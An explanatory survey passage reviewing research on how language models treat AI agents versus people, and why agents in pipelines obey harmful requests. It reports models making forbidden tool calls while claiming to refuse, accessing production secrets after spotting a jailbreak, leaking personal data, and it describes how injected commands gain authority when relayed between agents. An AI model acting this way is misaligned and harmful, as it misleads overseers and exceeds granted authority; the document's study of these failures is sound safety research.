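In experiments by Buyl and colleagues, telling a model that it was talking to another language model hardly changed how easily it was persuaded. In other experiments, models were less helpful when told they were dealing with an AI. The largest of these tested 24 recent models, which refused more requests when the requester said it was an AI agent. This is the best evidence against the idea that models are generally too credulous toward agents, but the setting was very different from those in which agents ran malware or forwarded harmful messages.

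### Requests from a declared AI agent

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, studied how models respond to people who want help gaining power or reducing someone else's. They define power broadly, as the capacity to get the outcomes one wants, so it includes money, rank, legal rights and public attention. Their test has four types of request:

- **Self-empowerment:** the requester gains power and nobody loses any.
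- **Disempowerment:** another party loses power and the requester gains none.
- **Power grab:** the requester gains what another party loses.
- **Control:** nobody's power changes, but a cautious model might still refuse. Some of these requests ask how a type of scam works, for example, or for a cover story.

The requests include no method or reason, so a model can't be reacting to illegal means or a bad motive. In one power grab, a researcher who has just finished a doctorate wants a new post with the power to set a scholarly archive's terms, which its contributors currently set by vote.

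Martorell and colleagues then rewrote the requests so that the requester presented itself as an AI agent, changing only the details that had to change. For example, the new doctor became "a newly deployed AI research agent". They excluded requests about health, because AI agents don't have health. That left 504 power requests and 192 controls.

The 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model received every request once, as a single message, with its reasoning switched off. A judge model counted a reply as a refusal if it gave no significant help toward the requester's goal. The table shows the average refusal rates.

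| Request type | Original requester | AI agent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 3.2% | 5.0% | 2.01 |
| Disempowerment | 13.6% | 19.9% | 2.24 |
| Power grab | 21.8% | 29.7% | 2.13 |
| Control | 20.3% | 23.3% | 1.43 |

Refusals rose for all four types, with no detectable difference between US and Chinese models. Across all the power requests, 23 of the 24 models leaned toward refusing the agent. The choice of judge doesn't seem to explain the result, since a second judge, used on five of the models, counted fewer refusals overall but found a similar increase for AI agents.

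### From odds ratios to refusal rates

The odds of a refusal are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing. An odds ratio of 2.13 means that the AI label multiplies those odds by 2.13. If a model refuses a request with probability $p$, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{2.13\,p}{1 - p + 2.13\,p}$$

Suppose a model has a 21.8% chance of refusing a particular power grab, the average rate for the original requests. The label raises its odds of refusing from 0.28 to 0.59, which is a 37% chance of refusal.

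However, the average in the table rose only to 29.7%. The odds ratio describes one model's response to one request, and many requests get nearly the same response whoever makes them. For example, if a model refuses three requests with probabilities of 1%, 50% and 99%, an odds ratio of 2.13 raises these to about 2%, 68% and 99.5%. The average rises from 50% to only 57%, although the odds of refusal more than double for every request.

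Across all the requests, the label raised the refusal rate by 2 to 8 percentage points, so it would be wrong to say that models are twice as likely to refuse an AI agent.

### Do more capable models react more strongly?

Martorell and colleagues scored each model's capability by its average accuracy on two sets of difficult exam questions. The scores ranged from 46.5% to 77.4%. For power requests, the odds ratio was multiplied by 1.2 for each additional standard deviation of capability. So if the label doubles the odds of refusal for a model of average capability, it multiplies them by 2.4 for a model one standard deviation above average and by 1.7 for a model one standard deviation below.

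The evidence for this trend is weak, but if it is real, wariness toward agents may grow as models improve. The analysis gives more weight to models whose answers changed often between the two versions, and when every model counts equally, the correlation with capability is no longer significant. The control requests showed almost no trend, but the difference between the two trends could be due to chance.

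Martorell and colleagues switched reasoning off, which makes their results harder to apply to the most capable systems, since those usually reason before they answer. In a preliminary comparison of eight models, reasoning lowered refusals on average, but they did not measure whether it also changed the gap in refusals between AI agents and other requesters.

### Suspicion of agents or reluctance to give them power

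If models were suspicious of agents in general, as the over-suspicion hypothesis predicts, the label should raise refusals for every kind of request. It raised refusals of the control requests, but only by 3 points. The larger effect on power requests suggests that models also object specifically to AI agents shifting power.

That objection extends to disempowerment, where the agent gains nothing and someone else loses power. The odds of refusal there more than doubled. Among power grabs, refusals increased most when the target was a single person, from 11.9% to 22.3%. When the target was a whole society, models already refused 38.7% of the original requests, and the label raised this to 45.2%.

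Refusing an agent in these cases may be good judgement. In the rewritten requests, the agent seeks power for itself and not for a user or company it serves, so it has no obvious principal. Helping it could do more harm than helping an ambitious researcher, and under the threshold rule a larger possible loss justifies more suspicion. Martorell and colleagues say that one could defend a bias against letting power flow to AI agents. Their judge may also have counted some sensible replies as refusals, since a model that only told the agent to consult its operator would have given no significant help toward the agent's goal.

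A more basic problem with reading the result as distrust of AI is that the original requests don't say that the requester is human. Martorell and colleagues reasonably assume that models will take an unidentified requester to be a person, but the rewritten version still adds an identity where there was none. Refusals also rose in a separate experiment that added nationalities for both the requester and the other party. The table compares the increases in percentage points.

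| Request type | Requester is an AI agent | Both parties have nationalities |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | +1.8 | +4.6 |
| Disempowerment | +6.3 | +8.6 |
| Power grab | +7.9 | +8.0 |
| Control | +3.1 | +4.4 |

Stating the requester's nationality raised refusals at least as much as the AI label did. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, because the second included health requests and put the requester's country in the system prompt. Models may also have been more cautious about some of the particular countries named, such as Russia and Iran. Still, part of the AI label's effect could come from adding any conspicuous detail about who is involved. A version in which the requester says "I am a human" would help settle this.

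### The same opinion from a user and from another AI

A model can also discount what an AI says without refusing to help it. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested this by changing only the stated source of an opinion. They asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then repeated each dilemma with an answer the model had not preferred, described as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI.

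Wang and Koch used one set of coefficients, with another AI as the baseline, to measure how far the model's whole distribution of answers moved along the scale. A positive coefficient for the user means that the user's answer moved the distribution further than the AI's did, but not necessarily toward the planted answer. They also measured trust more directly with the adoption rate, which is the share of cases in which the model then gave the planted answer a higher probability than its own original choice.

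| Model | Attributed to the model itself | To the user | To another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.2% |
| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% |

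Seven of the eight models adopted the user's answer more often than the other AI's, while Qwen-3.7-Max adopted the AI's slightly more often. The gap was 12 to 39 points in the first three models but less than 6 points in the last four.

These gaps could mean that models distrust AI systems or that they defer to users. A smaller test helps separate these explanations. On 20 of the dilemmas, Wang and Koch also presented the planted answer with no source, as "an earlier response to this question".

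| Model | No source | Another AI | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.8% | 12.9% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23.3% | 7.5% | 16.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 10.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% |

If models distrusted AI systems, they should have adopted an AI's answer less often than an answer with no source, but only GPT-5.4-mini did. GPT-4o treated the two almost equally and gave extra weight to the user's answer, which looks like ordinary deference to users. Each figure comes from at most 120 trials, so the differences of a few points mean little.

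Moral dilemmas also have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show which source deserved more weight. A model that ignores an AI's answer when it comes without an argument may still be swayed by several agents that argue for an answer. GPT-5.4 adopted another AI's answer 7.9% of the time. In a separate experiment, three other agents argued against its initial answer, and its confidence in that answer ended below 50% in 60.2% of trials. When all three agents supported its initial answer, its confidence ended below 50% in 17.9% of trials. Wang and Koch did not run the same discussion with people.

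### Sending money to people and to agents

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provided an early sign that models prefer people to AI agents. In the study, models played the Trust Game, a standard experiment in behavioural economics. The first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to the second, who gets triple the amount sent and may return some of it. Sending more is usually taken to indicate trust, because the sender depends on the other player's goodwill. Most models sent more to a partner described as human than to one described as a language-model agent.

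The amount sent is a poor measure of how much these models trust the other player, though. Xie and colleagues also ran a version in which the second player couldn't return anything, so any money sent was a gift. People in earlier studies sent an average of $6.00 in the Trust Game and $3.60 in this version, while GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30, respectively. Only about 60 cents of what GPT-4 sent seems to have depended on expecting something back. A model that sends less to an agent may therefore expect less honesty from it, or may just be less inclined to give money to a machine.

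The models also played human characters, each with a name, age and job. They may have been imitating how a person would treat a machine, and might treat other agents differently in their own work. The models were GPT-4 and others from the same period or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

### More personal data for agents

Martorell and colleagues cite one study with the opposite result, *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), which found that models disclosed more personal data when the recipient was an AI agent rather than a person. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large invented records containing details such as diagnoses and account numbers, along with a policy on handling them. One sentence described the recipient as either a person using a secure portal or an automated agent in a multi-agent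 pipeline. The researchers also varied whether the model replied in plain text or in JSON, a structured format that software can read. The table shows how often models disclosed data they should have withheld.

| Recipient | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

The rates are high because the researchers designed the scenarios to draw out private data. In a less adversarial test, models leaked it in 12% of cases.

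In plain text, the agent label raised leaks by 11.5 points. In JSON, it barely changed the average, but models differed widely. Claude leaked 10 points more to the agent than to the person, while Llama leaked almost 10 points less. Many agents exchange structured messages, so the plain-text result may not apply to them.

A follow-up with GPT-4o suggests that the effect comes mainly from the recipient's technical role, whether or not the recipient is human. El Yagoubi and colleagues added a third recipient, a human software engineer in a data-processing workflow. GPT-4o leaked an average of 4.2 items to the ordinary person, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent could easily be due to chance. The same follow-up on Llama found no reliable effect, although Llama had shown the largest gap in plain text.

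El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that training on conversations with people gives a model components that keep it from revealing personal data, and that these components are less active when the recipient is an agent. In a pilot on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, switching off one such component made the model reveal a Social Security number to a person. Copying internal activity from a conversation with a person into one with an agent restored the model's caution. They present this explanation as a hypothesis to test, and results from one small model can't establish it.

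### A speaker's label and its place in a system

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different things. PowerBench changed how the speaker was described to the model, for example as a person or an AI agent, but kept the speaker in the user's role. The malware experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues changed both the description and the role, moving the sender from user to caller in a pipeline.

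| Experiment | Place of the AI speaker | What the model had to do | Effect compared with a person or unlabelled speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martorell and colleagues | User's seat | Give advice, mostly about power | More refusals |
| Wang and Koch | Source of a quoted answer | Judge a moral dilemma | Less agreement than with a user in most models |
| Xie and colleagues | Partner in a game | Choose a sum of money | Less money sent by most models |
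| Buyl and colleagues | Conversation partner | Answer a disputed question | Almost none |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Recipient in a described pipeline | Release personal data | More disclosure in plain text |
| Lupinacci and colleagues | Caller in a working pipeline | Run a command | Slightly more obedience |

Models were more cautious when the AI was a user, an opinion-holder or a game partner than when it had a working role in a pipeline. This fits the idea that a speaker's role matters more than whether it is labelled an AI or a person, but the six experiments also differ in their models, tasks and wording, so the pattern is only suggestive. The comparison with a human engineer comes closest to a direct test, because it puts a person in a role much like the agent's. GPT-4o treated the engineer and the agent nearly alike, which also supports this idea.

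An agent's role may affect how much a model trusts it. An agent that takes the user's role and asks for power appears to be pursuing its own ends, whereas a model may have been instructed to defer to an agent that calls it in a pipeline. The same model could therefore be warier of the first agent and still trust the second far too much.

The requests also differed in how obvious the stakes were. A request to take over someone's position makes them clear, but a harmful command can look like routine maintenance. The PowerBench models also had no tools, so they were refusing to give advice rather than to take action.

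Even if the wariness carried over to pipelines, it would be too weak to prevent most of the failures there. In the later versions of the malware experiment, models ran the command on 74% of prompts when a user sent it. If an AI label raised the odds of refusal by a factor of 2.13, as it did for power grabs, models would still run the command on at least 57% of prompts, so a model can be warier of agents than of people and still be credulous toward both.

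The label is also a weak defence because the speaker usually controls it. Martorell and colleagues point out that their result gives AI agents an incentive to pose as humans. An honest agent that identifies itself as an AI would meet more refusals, which a hostile agent could avoid by not disclosing that it is one.

These experiments leave three combinations untested: a declared AI agent in the user role asking a model to run a command, a person in the caller role sending the same command, and a caller in a working pipeline asking for power. The first two could be tested with identical messages and tools. If models respond to the label, they should treat a declared agent differently from a person in both roles, whereas if they respond to the role, they should obey any caller more readily than a user, even when the caller is human.

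## Why suspicion of users may not carry over to agents

A model can refuse a harmful request from a user but carry out the same request from another agent without trusting agents more than people. There are at least five other possible explanations, and several can be true at once. The model may have learned to refuse only in conversations with users. It may be expected to obey the agent that calls it. It may be taking actions instead of writing text, it may see only part of what its caller saw, or it may leave safety to another member of its team. The last three would lead to the same mistake if a person had sent the message, so they don't depend on special trust in AI systems.

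### Refusals learned from users

The over-suspicion hypothesis assumes that a model applies its threshold to whoever is speaking, but training may leave this open. Suppose that every harmful request in a model's safety training came in a user turn, the part of a conversation that holds the user's messages. Let $h$ measure how harmful a request looks, and let $u$ be 1 if it comes in a user turn and 0 if it comes from anywhere else. The model's tendency to refuse might then be

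$$s = w\,h + v\,h\,u$$

where $w$ is caution that applies everywhere and $v$ is extra caution that applies only to users. In training, $u$ was always 1, so $s$ was always $(w + v)\,h$. Training therefore fixes the sum $w + v$ but not how it divides. If $v$ is 0, the model is just as careful with a message from a subagent. If $w$ is 0, it has no caution toward subagents at all. Nobody could tell these two cases apart with a test that uses only user turns.

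Real training sets are less uniform than this, and the evidence about what they contain is indirect. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as overwhelmingly concerned with text, especially harmful replies. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, nearly all of which test what a model writes. Both points are more about the form of the output than about who sent the model its input, and benchmarks show what researchers measure, which may differ from what developers train on.

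There is better evidence that safety training can teach a model to judge text by its position in the prompt. Li and Zhao summarise tests of models trained to reject prompt injection. These models rejected harmless reasoning up to 90% of the time when it came late in the prompt, and a single token associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. They had learned to rely on where attacks usually appear and what they usually look like. Because their training targeted injection, the tests show only that a model can learn such shortcuts, and ordinary refusal training may not teach them.

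The PowerBench results also fit this explanation, since the declared AI agents in that study spoke in the user turn, where a model should be cautious whatever the speaker's label. But an orchestrator's instructions can also reach a subagent in its user turn. The learned caution should apply in full there, so the explanation would not account for credulity toward those instructions.

A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same harmful requests. The requests would appear only in user turns for one copy, and would be spread over user turns, tool results and messages from agents for the other. If both copies then obeyed hostile agents equally often, the placement of the requests in the training data would not be the cause of that obedience.

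### The authority of a caller

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) proposes training models to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict, in order to stop prompt injection. The developer's system message ranks first, then the user, then text that arrives through tools.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that developers or users can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the "chain of command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply, as the core of the document. The original 2024 version, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, ranked the platform first, then the developer, the user and tools. By default, models had to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information, not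 orders. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the main changes to the document in August 2026, none of which concerns messages between agents, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records another revision that October.

Under a ranking like the 2024 one, the authority of an agent's message depends largely on how it arrives. If the payment agent opens an email from the supplier's agent, the email is a tool output and has no authority, but an instruction from the orchestrator that arrives as a user message has a user's authority.

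Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, explicitly covers other agents. It classifies parties as operators or users by their role in the conversation, "not by what kind of entity they are". An orchestrator therefore counts as an operator or user for its subagents, but what the subagents send back is only information. The table applies these rules to the supplier visit.

| Message | Standing | Example |
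|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to subagent | Instruction from an operator or user | "Pay the deposit" |
| Subagent to orchestrator | Information | The calendar agent reports that Tuesday is free |
| Outside agent to any of them | Information, with no duty to obey | The supplier's agent announces a new account number |

A subagent is therefore often right to treat its caller as a principal. In one OpenAI feature for developers, a root agent creates a tree of subagents and coordinates them through messages. A subagent that demanded proof of the user's wishes before each step would make such a system useless. When the orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay a deposit that the user requested, the payment agent is right to obey and isn't being credulous.

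However, a caller isn't entitled to everything it asks for just because it is a principal. Anthropic asks Claude to treat an operator like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer", and to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. This is close to the threshold rule. An orchestrator's position doesn't justify an order to install malware.

The ranking also has a weakness that appears only when agents relay messages. A command in a poisoned file has no authority, but if the orchestrator takes it seriously and passes it to a subagent, the subagent receives it from a principal. The command has then gained authority although nobody with authority wanted it, and a subagent that follows the ranking faithfully will be easier to exploit.

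Li and Zhao's definition makes the problem precise. Let $A$ be the authority the user granted and $\text{auth}(a)$ the authority that an action $a$ exercises. The action oversteps when

$$\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$$

An orchestrator can pass on no more than $A$, but the subagent sees only the orchestrator's words, not $A$ or where the command came from. Li and Zhao list the transfer of authority to subagents as an open problem. Subagents in OpenAI's feature share the root agent's tools, so a subagent can't tell from its tools whether its own authority is narrower.

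The malware experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues partly supports the authority explanation, because the prompt told the invoked agent to carry out other agents' operations. The status experiment found a smaller effect of rank alone. Li and Zhao also report that models overstep their authority with no attacker present. In tests of ordinary requests, the strongest model chose the wrong skill more than a third of the time, and under 15% of requests ended with the agent using only the authority it needed. If models keep track of authority this poorly in ordinary work, the same weakness may explain most of their mistakes with other agents.

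Anthropic's rules for outside agents don't start from suspicion either. Claude should be courteous to them, and may become suspicious "if it becomes clear they are being adversarial". This is safe enough when an outside agent gives instructions, since Claude never has to follow them. But if the agent makes a false claim, suspicion may come too late, because a polite lie about an account number doesn't make the sender look adversarial. Under the constitution, Claude should also judge how reliable any input is, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of the document's ideals.

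If the authority explanation is right, agents should obey callers more than they obey text from tools, and they should become more obedient when their job description tells them to serve their callers. If changing the job description had no effect, or if agents obeyed a web page as readily as an orchestrator, authority would not explain their behaviour.

### Writing a refusal and making a call

Safety training teaches a model to write refusals, but a subagent does much of its work through tool calls, and the training may not carry over to them. If so, comparing how a model responds to a user in a chat with how it responds to another agent in a pipeline confuses the effect of the sender with the effect of the task.

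Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models in February 2026 in simulated jobs in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. The models had mock tools and received requests for forbidden data or actions, most of which included a jailbreak. A program checked every tool call against rules for that field. The researchers collected 17,420 usable runs, including 3,887 with legitimate requests, and the program wrongly flagged 3.8% of the legitimate ones.

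In some runs, a model refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway. One model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document. The table shows how often this happened, and how often models made no forbidden call, under a neutral system prompt and under one that reminded them to check authorisation first.

| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | No forbidden call: reminder | Refused but acted: neutral | Refused but acted: reminder |
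|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% |

Even with the reminder, models refused in words but still made a forbidden call in 219 runs, or about 5%. The problem was worst in GPT-5.2 under a third prompt, which encouraged tool use. With that prompt, it made a forbidden call alongside 211 of its 266 refusals (79%), compared with 7% for Claude.

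Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. The program counted a refusal only if it appeared in the model's last message, after all the tool calls, and that message contained none of the personal data planted in the tools. A model that opened a record and then declined to share it would therefore count as refusing but acting. Opening the record was still forbidden, but the person who asked for the data didn't get it.

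Claude scored high mainly because it used its tools less. It made no tool call in 74% of the neutral runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, the share with no forbidden call fell to between 11% and 24% for all six models. Using tools less protects Claude from bad requests but could also make it less useful.

In some runs, Cartagena and Teixeira also used software to block the forbidden calls. This reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt, but the models tried to make forbidden calls about as often as without the block.

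Their main comparison takes both the words and the actions from one run, so it doesn't show whether a model would have refused the request in an ordinary chat. Gupta and colleagues added that condition in October 2026. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: a plain chat request, the same request with tools available, and a version with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. Half of the sets were harmless. Five open-weight models answered them, and a program again checked the tool calls. The main measure is

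$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

The table shows this gap with and without pressure. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of unsafe calls on requests that the model had not refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Gap | Gap under pressure | Unsafe calls on other requests |
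|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 14% |

Qwen made an unsafe call on about half of the requests it had refused in chat and on 62% of the others, so its refusals hardly predicted its actions. Llama and Gemma made unsafe calls about half as often on requests they had refused in chat as on the others, so some of their caution did carry over. Command R had the smallest gap, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

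Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages may reflect the prompts' wording as well as access to tools, because the tool versions named particular tools and the chat versions didn't. The models are also fairly small, and their tool calls were never executed.

The researchers then looked for a cause inside the models. For each model, they recorded internal activity on harmful and harmless chat prompts and took the difference between the two averages, which gives a "refusal direction". The strength of the refusal signal on any prompt is how far its activity points that way:

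$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad \text{signal} = x \cdot r$$

Here $x$ is the activity on that prompt and each $\mu$ is an average. In four of the five models, all but Llama, the signal was weaker in the tool versions. A weak signal also predicted unsafe calls in all five. Given one prompt that led to an unsafe call and one that didn't, the first had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

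If the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. Gupta and colleagues reset the signal on each tool prompt to its value on the matching chat prompt. This reversed only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models. In Gemma it reversed 90%, but there were few cases, and the reversal was almost always because Gemma stopped calling a tool. In all five models, the calls that still went ahead were usually unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool more than whether the call is safe.

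Another result casts doubt on even that reading for some models. Removing the signal from Qwen altogether reduced its unsafe calls from 46% to 24% and raised its refusals in chat from 78% to 94%. If the signal produced caution, removing it should have had the opposite effect. In Qwen, the signal may indicate harmful content without causing refusals.

The gap between writing and acting could explain why agents carry out so many harmful commands from anyone, but not why some models in the malware experiment obeyed a peer more than a user, because the agent had a terminal in both cases. The explanation would be wrong if models carried out requests no more often than they agreed to identically worded requests in text.

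### Missing context

A message can look less suspicious by the time it reaches the agent that acts on it. The invented numbers used earlier for the threshold rule show how much this can matter. There, 1% of messages were hostile and the agent's threshold was 4.8%. Suppose the supplier's agent writes from an unfamiliar address, which is 50 times as likely in a hostile message as in an honest one, and announces a new account number, which is 3 times as likely. If the two clues are independent, an agent that reads the whole email should put the odds of hostility at

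$$\frac{1}{99} \times 50 \times 3 \approx 1.5$$

which is a probability of about 60%. If the orchestrator overlooks the address and forwards only the account number, the payment agent has only the second clue:

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 3 \approx 0.03$$

This is a probability of about 3%, below the agent's threshold, so the agent pays. Its threshold and its ability to weigh evidence haven't changed, and it would have made the same mistake if a human assistant had forwarded the number. It could protect itself by asking where the number came from when no source is given.

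The design of many systems makes this loss likely. In the software that Srinivasan and colleagues built for *Aligning AI Teams*, each agent has its own conversation, and agents don't share their reasoning or chat history. They can pass on what they know about a request only through messages or shared files.

The malware experiment best supports the explanation, because nearly all of the gap between peers and users came from an attack whose suspicious wording the caller could remove. In Microsoft's "onboarding buddy" test, the first agent similarly replaced an attacker's request with friendly questions of its own. But neither experiment deliberately varied how much context the second agent received.

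Missing context can't explain every failure. In the Tencent experiment on inherited plans, models had much more information when they received a full working history than when they received the harmful request directly, yet they did more harm.

Researchers could test this explanation by having the calling agent forward the original text and its source in half of the runs, and only the command in the other half. If the receiving agent obeyed equally often in both, that would be evidence against the explanation. Further runs that forward the command with only its source would show whether agents need to see the suspicious wording or just need to know where the command came from. Li and Zhao list tracking an instruction's origin through several steps as another open problem.

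### Shared responsibility

An agent may notice that something is wrong and leave it to another agent to fix. The payment agent might assume that the orchestrator has confirmed the new account number, while the orchestrator assumes that the payment agent will check it before paying. This can happen even if neither believes that the supplier's agent is honest.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this kind of failure in groups of Claude agents. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000.

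No program could meet both the safety and the cost requirements. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. A budget of $1,000 per patient would pay for treating 14, at most half of the cases. Catching 27 of the 28 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team of one manager and eight coders.

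A second task was to build a news recommender that limited misinformation and attracted views, and it was also impossible to fully meet both goals. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored on safety than a single agent running the same model. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task, and the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation in the second.

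| Model | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |

Teams of more capable models appeared less safe on the sepsis task, but the recommender results don't follow that pattern. Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the recommender task. So neither a model's behaviour on its own nor its team's result on a different task predicts how a team of its copies will behave.

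Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, teams did all three less often than single agents. This is more striking than it may seem, because a team has nine agents that could run the test. If a single agent would test the program 60% of the time, and each team member tests independently with probability $c$, the team tests less often only when

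$$1 - (1 - c)^9 < 0.6$$

which requires $c$ to be below 10%. The 60% is an invented figure, but at any similar rate each agent must become far less likely to check once it has colleagues.

The researchers then estimated how much of the safety gap remained between runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing. Averaged over the five models, the gap on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of it. On the recommender task they accounted for only 16%, which could be due to chance. No team running Mythos Preview noticed any harm from the recommender in the basic setup, yet those teams scored within 3 points of a single agent. Shared responsibility therefore explains the gap well on the sepsis task but poorly on the recommender task.

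Even the 84% may be too high. The researchers randomly assigned runs to teams or single agents, but they didn't randomise the agents' behaviour within a run, so whatever led an agent to test the program may also have improved it in other ways. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final result. It had to support every label with a quotation, but it may have searched more thoroughly for attempted fixes in runs that ended well.

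In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system and named one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the team's safety score by 32 points on average, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the document alone. On the recommender, it brought teams to within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

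Several plausible measures did not reliably close the gap, including having agents review one another's code, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system also didn't reliably work. This fits the idea of diffused responsibility, since a duty that everyone shares is easy to leave to others. But the lead had both a duty and the authority to change other agents' work, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

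Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. Teams running Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent. Adding an independent ethics lead raised their score above the single agent's, and also adding a safety document raised it further. The gaps were smaller in most of the newer models.

These experiments included no hostile agents, so they don't measure credulity directly. Staying within an assigned task is also often sensible, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can do damage. But the experiments do offer a reason why an agent might fail to check a message it has grounds to doubt. Claude showed a similar attitude in one of Cartagena and Teixeira's transcripts, where it identified a jailbreak and then requested four production secrets, reasoning that it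 would "let the access controls handle" the question of permission.

Repeating the team experiment with a hostile message would show whether diffused responsibility affects credulity. If an agent solely responsible for safety obeyed the message as often as an agent that was one of eight coders, diffused responsibility would not explain the obedience.

### Separating the explanations

An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the request the same and changing one feature of the message's setting at a time. It would vary the speaker's label, the channel the message arrives through, whether the agent has to write or act, and the agent's assigned role, including both its job description and its responsibility for the result. To test for missing context, the experiment would also need to present the message with and without its original surroundings.

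| Change, with everything else fixed | More harmful compliance would support |
|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI instead of a person | Special trust in agents |
| The message is in a tool result instead of a user turn | Training data |
| The agent makes a tool call instead of writing a reply | The gap between writing and acting |
| The agent receives a bare command instead of the full text | Missing context |
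| The job is to serve callers instead of to assist generally | Authority |
| The agent is one of several responsible for safety instead of the only one | Shared responsibility |

Moving a harmful instruction from a user turn to a tool result is especially informative because explanations based on training data and authority predict opposite results. If models learned to refuse only in user turns, they should be more likely to obey the instruction in a tool result. If they follow the instruction hierarchy, they should be less likely to obey it there, because a tool result has no authority. Both effects could be present and partly cancel out, so a small difference would not rule out either explanation.

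The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. The six changes have two settings each, which makes 64 combinations. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points when models comply about half the time takes roughly 400 runs per setting. Every run counts toward all six comparisons, so about 13 runs of each combination, or some 830 per model, would be enough. Testing whether one change strengthens another, such as whether a caller's authority matters more for actions than for words, would take about four times as many. The runs would have to be independent, so the requests would need to vary. Including an equal number of honest messages would show whether a setting makes agents worse at telling hostile messages from honest ones or just more compliant.

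Researchers have tested parts of this design. PowerBench changed the speaker's label, but only in the user turn and for requests that called for a written answer. The status experiment changed rank but didn't give the agents tools. Gupta and colleagues compared writing with acting, but also changed the wording. Srinivasan and colleagues changed who was responsible for safety, but didn't include hostile messages. Lupinacci and colleagues used real commands and real tools, but changed the label, the job description and the text the agent received all at once.

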